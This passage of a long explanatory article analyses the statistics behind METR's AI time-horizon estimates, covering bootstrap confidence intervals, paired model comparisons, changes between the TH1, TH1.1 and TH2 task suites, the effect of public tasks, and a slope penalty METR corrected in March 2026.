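Four families are also not always enough. If each of the four has two long tasks, and the AI model fails one and passes the other, then each time a resample draws one of these families, it has a one in four chance of picking the passed task twice. The proportion of resamples without a failure on a long task then rises back to 4.7%, the same as for three families in which the AI model fails every task.

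Cotra counts 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, had mixed results on ten, and never solved the other five. If those five tasks belong to five different families, few resamples lack them all, and the ten mixed tasks add some failures too. But many resamples contain only one or two of the five, and these resamples give the flat curves and long horizons that produce the upper limit of 66 hours.

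*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much a fit can depend on long failures. It uses a different measure, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on questions that it must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The available tests included few long tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary tests, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would score 0% on all of them lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Because those scores are assumed, 19 minutes is no more a measurement than 150 minutes is, but the gap between them shows how little the real data constrained the upper end.

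When METR published the TH1 interval for Opus 4.5, it attributed the upper limit of more than 20 hours to a lack of long tasks and said it would be surprised if the true horizon were that long. The upper limit is therefore a poor guide to how capable an AI model might plausibly be. People who use the model or test it on other tasks have information that the bootstrap does not include.

### Comparing two AI models

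Two AI models can have intervals that overlap almost completely even though one is clearly better. The main uncertainty is whether the suite's tasks are unusually easy or hard for AI models, which affects both models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between AI models for this reason. A resample with many easy tasks raises all the horizons together.

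Suppose a second AI model takes the invented suite of 24 families and gets the same results as the first, except that it passes all six runs, not three, on one task in each of four families. Its overall success rate is 54%, compared with 50% for the first, and each model's interval extends about 17 percentage points either way, so the intervals alone barely distinguish the two. If the computer redrew families and tasks separately for each model, the second would have the higher success rate less than two thirds of the time.

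If both AI models get the same resampled suite, however, the better one never falls behind, because it did no worse on any task. It comes out ahead in 96% of resamples. In the other 4%, none of the four tasks on which the models differ is drawn, so they tie. (Resampling the runs as well would add a little noise to both models' results.) This paired comparison is more sensitive because the difficulty of the suite cancels out.

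On TH1, METR estimated a horizon of 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4, with an interval from 44 to 144, and 114 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.1, with an interval from 56 to 215. Most of each interval lies inside the other, but METR reported that Opus 4.1 had the longer horizon in 97% of resamples.

If the errors in the two log horizons were independent and normally distributed with the published widths, Opus 4.1 would lead in only 73% of resamples. A lead in 97% requires a correlation of about 0.9 between the errors, which is plausible because two versions of the same AI model probably find the same tasks hard. With that correlation, the ratio of the two horizons would be 1.3, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to about 1.8. The size of the improvement is therefore unclear, but the evidence that Opus 4.1 is better is fairly strong. It falls just short of the usual two-sided 95% standard,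 which would require a lead in 97.5% of resamples.

Comparing two AI models this way works only if both are evaluated on the same redrawn tasks. METR runs the bootstrap independently for each model, according to its March 2026 note. Separate redraws are fine for individual intervals, but ranking two models requires redrawing the tasks jointly or analysing the differences task by task.

Even with pairing, small differences between AI models don't matter much. In its note on limitations, METR describes the errors for relative comparisons as only "a bit smaller" than those for single horizons, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the success rates of different models across tasks. Models with different strengths share less error, so pairing probably helps most when comparing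 closely related models like Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

### How far to trust the intervals

The bootstrap treats the suite as a random sample of families from a larger pool, but METR did not choose its tasks that way. METR has acknowledged that it updated the suite without rigid selection criteria, and that the process showed the importance of defining which tasks the suite should represent. Its note on limitations says that, like most developers of such tests, it mostly writes tasks that AI models cannot do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. If that choice makes the tasks unusually hard or easy for AI models compared with people, every resample has the same bias, and the interval does not reflect it.

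Redrawing also uses only the families that METR already has. The same note reports that horizons on visual computer tasks, where an AI model has to operate a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's software tasks. No interval in the table above comes close to including a difference of that size, nor should it, because the intervals estimate how much the horizon would change with another set of software tasks of the kind METR writes.

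The calculation also holds the human times fixed in every resample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

Percentile intervals are also too narrow when there are few families, even if the families are a random sample. In the extreme case of three families, a bootstrap that redraws families has a 1/27, or 3.7%, chance of drawing the one with the lowest average success rate three times. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit of the 95% interval for the overall average is the lowest family average. By the same argument, the upper limit is the highest. If each family's average is equally likely to be above or below the true value, all three fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, and the interval then misses it.

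The shortfall shrinks as the number of families grows. If the family averages follow a normal distribution, an interval of this kind contains the true value about 90% of the time with 10 families, 93% with 20 and 94.5% with 79. The shortfall arises partly because the bootstrap measures how far the families spread around their own average, which is always a little less than their spread around the true average. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread from a small sample.

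This defect is minor for an AI model in the middle of METR's range. Dozens of families provide some information about its horizon, and the double counting of tasks and runs helps offset the defect. In the invented suite of 24 families, the interval for the success rate should be about 8% wider to make up for the small number of families, and the double counting already widens it by 5%.

For an AI model near the top of the range, far fewer than 79 families matter. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so at most 31 families contain one, and fewer if some of those tasks are related. The model's failures come from only some of these families. A percentile interval that depends on so few families could well contain the true horizon less than 95% of the time, even when it looks extremely wide. If METR happened to write five long tasks that suit Opus 4.6 badly, resampling those five tasks would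 not reveal it.

Because these intervals are lopsided, their limits depend on which of two standard methods is used to turn resamples into an interval. METR uses percentiles of the resampled horizons directly as the limits. The alternative, often called the basic bootstrap, assumes that the original estimate tends to miss the true horizon in the same way that resampled horizons miss the original estimate, so it flips the resamples around that estimate. If resampled horizons often come out far too high, the original estimate may be far too high as well. On the log scale, flipping the interval for Opus 4.6 would give limits of 2.2 and 27 hours instead of 5.3 and 66.

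The two methods give nearly the same intervals when the resamples are symmetric, but here METR's method gives intervals that extend further up from the estimate, while the other method's extend further down. Fieller's method supports METR's choice, since its intervals for AI models near the top of a suite also extend much further up than down.

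## What happens when the tests are rerun or the task suite is enlarged

A bootstrap uses existing test results to estimate how far a horizon would move with other runs or other tasks. METR has also run new tests. When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it published results for five AI models tested on the TH1 tasks under two different testing programs. It also published horizons on the enlarged suite for 14 AI models that already had a horizon on TH1.

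### The same tasks with new software

To see whether the switch from Vivaria to Inspect mattered, METR compared the results of five AI models on the TH1 tasks alone. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| AI model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% |
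| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

The horizon from each program lies well inside the other program's interval. This does little to confirm the intervals because, as METR noted, they also allow for a different choice of tasks.

The changes give a rough measure of the variation between runs. Their typical size (the root mean square on the log scale) is a factor of 1.28. Each change contains the noise of two measurements, so the noise in one measurement is smaller by a factor of √2 on the log scale. If the changes were due entirely to differences between runs, a 95% interval for run noise would extend a factor of 1.4 in each direction. The intervals in the table are wider, extending by factors of 1.8 to 3.5, averaged over the two directions.

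Independent errors combine by adding their variances, so run noise that would produce a factor of 1.4 by itself accounts for only a quarter of the variance behind an interval with a factor of 2. If METR could remove this noise completely with unlimited runs, the interval would shrink only to a factor of 1.8. However, the factor of 1.4 is a loose estimate because it comes from only five pairs. Assuming normally distributed errors, it could be anything from 1.2 to 2.3.

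The agreement between runs on the same task suggests even less run noise. If the correlation between runs is 2/3, roughly the value in GPT-5's results, and each task is run six times, chance differences between runs contribute about 8% of the variance and the choice of tasks contributes the rest. A rerun should then rarely change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.3 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, 1.4 for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.6 for Opus 4.5. Only GPT-4o's horizon changed by more than this, falling by a factor of 1.5.

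An interval's limits can move more than the estimate. On the same tasks, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% between the two programs, but the upper limit of its interval rose by 77%, from 4.1 to 7.3 hours.

### How much of the change came from the software

METR used different scaffolds (the software that turns a language model into an agent) with Vivaria and Inspect, so the comparison is not a pure rerun. A better scaffold can raise the success rate on the same tasks.

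METR looked for such an effect with paired t-tests. For each AI model, it took the difference between the two success rates on every task, then checked whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. As in the comparison of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, pairing can reveal differences far too small to show up in the horizon intervals. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. If the software made no difference, two or more significant results out of five would occur only about 2% of the time. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and did slightly better with Vivaria's, for reasons it did not identify.

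METR also compared the AI models' scores on each task between Vivaria and Inspect. Vivaria gave the higher average on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes to GPT-4o and o3. Only three of the 82 tasks showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. METR looked at the outlying tasks in detail and found no systematic pattern.

Three of the AI models also took the enlarged suite under both programs. Together with the earlier results, this gives four horizons for each, in minutes:

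| AI model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new suite, the choice of program hardly mattered. This is a little odd for o3, which did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. Most of those tasks are also in the new suite, so a consistent advantage for Vivaria should have appeared there too. Either part of o3's earlier difference was due to chance, or it depended on tasks that METR later revised or removed.

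The table also shows that the effect of new tasks is hard to isolate. The new suite raised o3's horizon by 23% in the Vivaria results and by 53% in the Inspect results. The effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was close to zero with either program. METR thinks the horizons changed between suites mainly because of the tasks and random noise, and that the software contributed relatively little.

### From 170 to 228 tasks

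TH1.1 has 34% more tasks than TH1. It has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, which is more than twice as many as TH1, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. METR had left the added tasks out of the original suite, and they later passed its quality checks. METR listed the old and new horizons of seven AI models side by side. These horizons are again in minutes, and all predate the correction of March 2026.

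| AI model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Upper limit divided by lower, TH1 | Upper limit divided by lower, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
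| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% | 11.5 | 4.3 |

(Some figures differ by a few minutes from those in the software comparison, which METR calculated separately.)

The estimate for Opus 4.5 gained by far the most precision. With more long tasks in the suite, the upper limit for its time horizon fell from 21 hours to 12, even though the estimate itself rose.

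The larger suite narrowed some models' intervals but not others. If METR had added 34% more tasks at every length, all else being equal, an interval whose upper limit was 4 times its lower limit would have shrunk until the upper limit was 3.3 times the lower. The intervals for Opus 4 and o3 narrowed by roughly that much or more. GPT-5's stayed as wide as before, perhaps because its higher horizon left fewer tasks longer than it. The intervals for the two GPT-4 models became slightly wider. These models have horizons of a few minutes, so tasks of several hours add almost no information about them.

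The time horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell between TH1 and TH1.1, while those of every AI model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards rose. Tasks of a few minutes probably became harder for AI models relative to their human times, and tasks of several hours became easier, since a suite that was easier or harder throughout would have moved all the horizons in the same direction. These changes make the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

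The switch from Vivaria to Inspect is not the main reason for the fall at the lower end. METR ran the first version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, and its horizon still fell by 35%. Inspect may have contributed to the November version's larger fall.

Revisions to existing tasks may have contributed as well. METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and the human times of 26, including 13 tasks where it changed both. A new human time changes a task's measured length even if every AI model gets the same result on it. Correcting a faulty scoring function can turn failures into successes, and closing a loophole can do the reverse.

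METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In its March 2026 note, METR added that tasks vary in topic, messiness and other ways, so the measured horizon depends heavily on which types happen to be common at a given length. A handful of easy 3-hour tasks could raise GPT-5's horizon without affecting GPT-4's. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

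### Why staying inside the old intervals proves little

METR reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, and six of the seven in the table do. The exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. Its old horizon of 8.5 minutes is also above the new upper limit of 7.5.

The two suites share most of their tasks, so six out of seven is weaker support for the 95% intervals than it would be if the suites were independent. TH1.1 keeps 155 of the 170 tasks in TH1, including all 66 SWAA tasks, which take seconds and add little information about horizons of minutes or hours. The longer tasks matter more, and TH1.1 has 162 of them, including 89 of the original 104.

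A simple calculation shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose the longer tasks are independent and equally informative, so that a log horizon behaves like an average over them. Let the old suite have n₁ tasks and the new one n₂, with s tasks in both. Dividing the variance of the change in the estimate by the variance of the old estimate gives

1 + n₁/n₂ − 2s/n₂

The 1 represents the error in the old estimate, and n₁/n₂ the error in the new one. The last term removes the error they share, because a shared task that happens to suit an AI model raises both estimates equally.

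With 104 old tasks, 162 new ones and 89 in common, the result is 0.54. Its square root is 0.74, so the standard deviation of the change is 0.74 times the standard error of the old estimate. If the old intervals were correct, a new estimate would fall outside its old interval only 0.8% of the time. With 162 completely new tasks, this would happen 13% of the time. That is more than 5% because a 95% interval is meant to contain the true horizon, and the new estimate has its own error.

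If METR's intervals were only half as wide as they should be on the log scale, 82% of the new estimates would still fall inside them because of the overlap. The observed share was six out of seven, or 86%, so this check could easily miss even a serious flaw in the intervals. The seven AI models also aren't separate tests, since they all took the same tasks and their errors are correlated.

The one estimate that fell outside is not strong evidence against the intervals either. The calculation assumes that shared tasks give the same results both times, but METR revised 53 of them and retested the AI models. If all 53 revised tasks were longer ones and counted as new, the suites would share only 36 longer tasks. A new estimate would then have a 7% chance of falling outside a correct interval, so one miss among seven AI models would not be surprising.

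The new doubling time also lies inside the old interval, but METR pointed out that the old and new task suites overlap, while the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks.

### TH2 and tasks of a week or more

TH1.1 soon had too few hard tasks for new AI models. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) describes a June test in which METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do. An upper bound depends on failures, and Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public AI model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not set a bound, and said that testing alone could not provide one without more hard tasks.

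METR still considered the Mythos 5 results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. These conclusions rest partly on evidence about earlier AI models and information from Anthropic, neither of which a bootstrap over tasks takes into account.

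Five months later, Kinniment and colleagues extended the range of task lengths with TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The article cites The Information for the figure and gives no confidence interval.

The earlier formulas show how longer tasks could narrow the interval for such an AI model. Suppose its horizon is 40 hours and it is tested on the idealised suite of about 80 unrelated tasks between 1 second and 16 hours, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling and six runs per task that count as 1.4 independent runs. Fieller's method gives a lower limit of about 10 hours and an upper limit too large to be informative. Extending the suite to 160 hours, with the same five tasks per doubling, would require about 17 more tasks. The interval would then run from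 about 19 to 140 hours, which is still wide but excludes horizons of a few hours and of a year.

This calculation assumes the length of every task is known, but Faisal reports that most human times in TH2 are estimates. Timing several people on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive, so length is hardest to determine for the tasks that do most to limit the upper end of the interval.

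TH2's tasks are more open-ended than TH1.1's, so it may also measure something different. Changing the kind of work can shift a horizon by much more than the 57% change between TH1 and TH1.1. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its AI models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used company data to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. The comparison is rough because it sets extrapolated horizons against internal company data, but the gap is far larger than any sampling interval for an AI model in the middle of METR's range.

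A few of the new tasks test judgement. In one, AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. When the task is to design evaluations, human ratings add variation that automatic scoring lacks, since two researchers may disagree about the same design. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

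METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A task that every AI model fails cannot show which model is better if it is scored only as success or failure. METR's ratings are more informative. Faisal reports that every AI model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

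## How much a few long tasks move an estimate

During 2025, the horizons of leading AI models on TH1 rose from about 1 hour to nearly 5. Only 14 of the suite's 170 tasks take people between 1 and 4 hours. The AI researcher shash42 drew attention to that count in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), a post arguing that people were inferring far too much from METR's chart. (Some coverage garbled the point: The Decoder reported that the whole test covers only 14 samples.)

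### Tasks in each length band

| Suite | Length band | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Under 1 minute | 66 |
| TH1 | 1 to 2 hours | 8 |
| TH1 | 2 to 4 hours | 6 |
| TH1 | 8 hours or more | 14 |
| TH1 | All other lengths | 76 |
| TH1.1 | Up to 4 minutes | 82 |
| TH1.1 | 4 minutes to 8 hours | 115 |
| TH1.1 | 8 hours or more | 31 |

If a suite has n tasks for every doubling of human time, solving one more task raises the estimated horizon by 1/n of a doubling. This is because, without family weights, the fitted logistic curve predicts as many successes in total as the AI model had, and shifting the curve one doubling to the right adds n predicted successes. The rule assumes that the slope stays the same and that the suite extends well beyond the horizon on both sides.

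TH1's 14 tasks cover two doublings, so n is 7 tasks per doubling in that range. Solving one more task raises the horizon by about 10%, and solving two more raises it by 22%. These changes are small compared with an interval that extends a factor of two each way, but some of the differences between models that people read from the chart are no larger. GPT-5's horizon on TH1 was 138 minutes, 21% above Claude Opus 4.1's 114 minutes, which is about the difference that solving two more tasks would make.

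A commenter on shash42's post made a similar point using overall success rates, which were about 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. That five-point difference would be 8 or 9 tasks out of 170, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's.

The count of 14 understates how much data METR had, since tasks of 30 minutes or 8 hours also provide considerable information about a 2-hour horizon. If the 14 tasks were the only data, the slope were known and six runs counted as 1.4, GPT-5's interval would extend a factor of about 2.8 each way. METR's interval extends a factor of 2.0, which implies that the 14 tasks supply less than half of the information. The rest comes from shorter and longer tasks, and its reliability depends on how well a logistic curve describes success.

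Opus 4.6 has more tasks near its horizon, the 31 in TH1.1 that take 8 hours or more, but none far above it. In April 2026, critics broke down its results by task length. It succeeded in 98% of runs on the 82 tasks of up to 4 minutes, and in 94% on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. The critics concluded that the shortest tasks add almost no information. Successes on these tasks do add little, but METR found that the few failures on short tasks have a large effect on the estimate.

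### The horizon without the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but 34 of the 228 in TH1.1 are public: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. An AI company could train on these, deliberately or by accident, although the public listings ask companies not to. In its March 2026 note, METR recalculated every horizon from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

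To find the cause, METR listed the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had not solved in every run:

| Task | Collection | Runs passed by Opus 4.5 | Runs passed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Rust CodeContests inference | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| NanoGPT chat RL | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
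| Local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from RE-Bench. On the four RE-Bench tasks in the table, the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%. The table omits the fifth task because Opus 4.5 already solved it every time.

The curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results predicts a success rate of about 56% on 8-hour tasks, or 2.8 successes on five of them. If Opus 4.6 also solved the fifth RE-Bench task, it had about 4.9 successes, roughly two more than predicted. Removing those two extra successes lowered the horizon by about three quarters of a doubling. One task's worth of success can therefore move the horizon by almost 30% near the top of the suite, compared with 10% in the middle of TH1.

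METR considers the scores legitimate, rather than a result of Opus 4.6 having seen the tasks before. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task from the suite, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. RE-Bench tasks involve making code or a machine learning system as good as possible, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well at this kind of optimisation in other tests. METR suspects that the result is just an example of how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

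The private tasks include nothing from RE-Bench, so the 7-hour estimate describes a suite with less machine learning research and doesn't show that the 12-hour estimate is wrong. Both estimates lie inside METR's published interval. But METR could reasonably have used only private tasks from the start, and its headline number would then have been 40% lower.

Removing the public tasks changes the estimated growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 even more than it changes the horizon itself. On the full suite, the horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, from 4.9 to 12 hours. If Opus 4.5's horizon changed by at most 10% when METR removed the public tasks, the growth on private tasks was only a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, though Opus 4.6 is still ahead.

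A post by shash42 warns that a company could raise its horizon by training on many machine learning engineering tasks and capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Most of the tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours are of these two kinds, according to the topic descriptions in the paper that introduced HCAST. Such training could raise the company's horizon even if it had no interest in METR's chart. Deleting public tasks can expose training on the tasks themselves but not on their topics, because the private tasks cover the same topics.

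### Why solving more tasks can lower the horizon

In another test in its note, METR marked every Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

The cause is the slope, which a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten because maximum likelihood penalises confident errors heavily. If the curve gives a run a 99.9% chance of success and the run fails, the logarithm of the likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure at 50%. One failure on a trivial task therefore lowers it as much as ten failures on tasks at the horizon, and flattening the whole curve reduces that penalty with the least harm to the rest of the fit.

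Once METR had removed the short failures, the fit no longer needed to be so flat. The published 50% and 80% horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.41 to about 0.65 per doubling of human time. These are the predictions from the two curves:

| Human time | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
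| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The altered curve is higher for tasks of up to about 5.5 hours and lower for longer ones, so it is steeper. In the earlier formula, log h = x̄ + c/β, x̄ is the centre of the informative tasks and c is the log odds of success there. If an AI model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, that centre is well below the horizon. The model succeeds at tasks there more often than not, so c is positive, and a steeper slope shortens the horizon by moving it closer to the centre. If the horizon is near the middle of the suite, c is near zero and the slope hardly matters. This fits METR's finding that the alteration substantially lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and of no other AI model.

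So about 3 of the 12 hours come from occasional failures on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Those failures are not evidence that Opus 4.6 can handle longer projects. By the same mechanism, extra successes on very long tasks flatten the curve and can lower the 80% horizon.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 2- to 4-hour tasks

According to shash42, an early sign of trouble was the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's original paper of March 2025. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, but it succeeded on nearly 60% (±15 points) of tasks of 1 to 2 hours, which would seem to put its horizon above 1 hour.

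The estimate is that low because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks between 2 and 4 hours. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve predicts success rates of about 42% on the eight tasks in the 1- to 2-hour band and 29% on the six in the 2- to 4-hour band. That makes 3.4 and 1.7 successes, or 5.1 in total. The actual figures were about 4.8 and 0, so the curve is close on the total but far off on how the successes divide between the two bands. It runs below the 95% error bars for the 30- to 60-minute and 1- to 2-hour bands.

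In the comments, shash42 suggested instead setting the horizon at the start of the first length band in which the success rate falls below 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would apparently give 2 hours, which is outside METR's later interval of 28 to 94 minutes on TH1. The bootstrap varies the tasks and runs but always fits the same type of curve, so its interval doesn't account for this kind of disagreement between methods.

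Zero successes out of six is less surprising than it looks. If an AI model had a 29% chance of success on each task and the tasks were unrelated, it would fail all six 13% of the time. Most of the tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, and this similarity makes failing all six even more likely. Companies were wary of training AI models in hacking in early 2025, and shash42 guessed that this was why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the tasks. Opus 4.5 later had a similar dip. It succeeded on about a quarter of the 2- to 4-hour tasks and about half of the 4- to 16-hour tasks, so length can't be what made the shorter group harder.

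If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved three of the six, its horizon would have risen to roughly 80 minutes by the one-task rule. That increase is well within METR's interval, but it is also more than a third of a doubling, and it could depend entirely on whether a company trained its model on security exercises.

### Rankings, forecasts and the long trend

In the post, shash42 concluded that nobody should make large inferences from 14 tasks about when AI will match people generally, whether Chinese companies are catching up with American ones, or how good an individual AI model is. shash42 did not blame METR, whose published task data made the criticism possible. One of the original paper's authors replied that they disagreed with some of the claims, but the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their own list of reasons why people overrate time horizons.

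The most disputed claim was that the logistic curve almost automatically produces the exponential trend. To support it, shash42 calculated horizons from only each AI model's overall success rate and a fixed slope, and got the same kind of trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, responded by fitting a deliberately crude alternative curve, which also gave exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success at each task length using only tasks of similar length. The overall trend was similar, though the intervals were somewhat wider because tasks of very different lengths no longer contributed to each estimate.

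The METR employee explained that the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, while AI models' raw scores have improved at a roughly steady rate. By the one-task rule, each newly solved task adds a fixed fraction of a doubling, so solving new tasks at a steady rate makes the horizon grow exponentially. That steady rate comes from the AI models' progress, not from the curve. If they had stopped solving new tasks for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing too. The replies are right about this, and shash42's calculation from success rates is as consistent with them as with the criticism.

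Another commenter argued that the case for exponential progress rests not just on the tasks near the current horizon but also on the preceding six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. METR has found such trends in several other domains, though with horizons of very different lengths. The reply was that the AI industry has changed so much that a six-year trend is little help in predicting the future, and that a good measure of the recent trend would be far more useful, but 14 tasks are too few to provide one.

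These two arguments concern different spans of time. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, or nearly eight doublings. Halving the estimate for Opus 4.6 would remove one of those doublings and leave a very steep rise. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by 1.3 doublings, and halving the later estimate would remove most of that growth. The critics' evidence therefore doesn't overturn the long trend, but it does undermine most claims about acceleration over a few months or about whether one release was ahead of schedule. The defenders' evidence doesn't justify forecasts, since a well-measured past trend may not continue.

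The April 2026 critics also objected to comparisons between AI models, noting that the intervals of GPT-4 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. METR's staff replied that differences between models are generally significant, because the models share most of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. That argument is weaker when one model is exceptionally good at a particular kind of task, as Opus 4.6 is on RE-Bench. Deleting the public tasks doesn't change the order of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it removes more than half of the gap in hours between them.

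Nobody disputed that the remedy was to add longer tasks. The April critics asked for tasks of 16 hours to 5 days and wondered why METR, which has the money, had not already made them. METR's staff said they were working on it and that money was not the only obstacle. Collecting the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years, and the times are still incomplete. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours also depends on other people or earlier projects, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained test.

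New tasks can go out of date quickly. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a suite of tasks in which AI models recreate existing programs. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. The tasks turned out to be less representative than those METR already had, and AI models had partly saturated the suite before its developers finished it.

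## What other statistical models say about the estimates and their intervals

METR's bootstrap fits the same kind of curve to every resample, so a wrong curve shape or a mistake in the fitting procedure affects them all in the same way, and the interval doesn't reflect the resulting error. One such mistake was the penalty on steep slopes that METR removed in March 2026.

### The penalty in METR's calculation

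Until 3 March 2026, METR did not choose h and β by maximum likelihood alone. As METR explained in its research note of that month, the procedure maximised this quantity for each AI model:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

C was 10. Subtracting β² favours flat curves. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which statisticians often use to stop a statistical model from following noise in a small dataset. It makes sense when values near zero are plausible. Here, a slope near zero would mean that human time hardly affects success, which METR's data plainly contradict.

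The penalty flattened the curves, which raised the horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. A flatter curve moves the horizon further from the centre of the informative tasks, as the failures on short tasks did for Opus 4.6. Suppose the informative tasks centre on 3 hours, and an AI model with a slope of 0.41 per doubling has a horizon of 12 hours, two doublings higher. If a penalty flattens the slope by 10% and leaves predicted success at the centre unchanged, predicted success falls to 50% after 2.2 doublings instead of two, and the horizon becomes 14 hours. A weak AI model's horizon is below the centre, so flattening the curve lowers it.

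METR found this pattern. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models, lowered those of weak ones and had less effect on those in between. It had also generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected the mistake by setting C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

### Other curves for Opus 4.6

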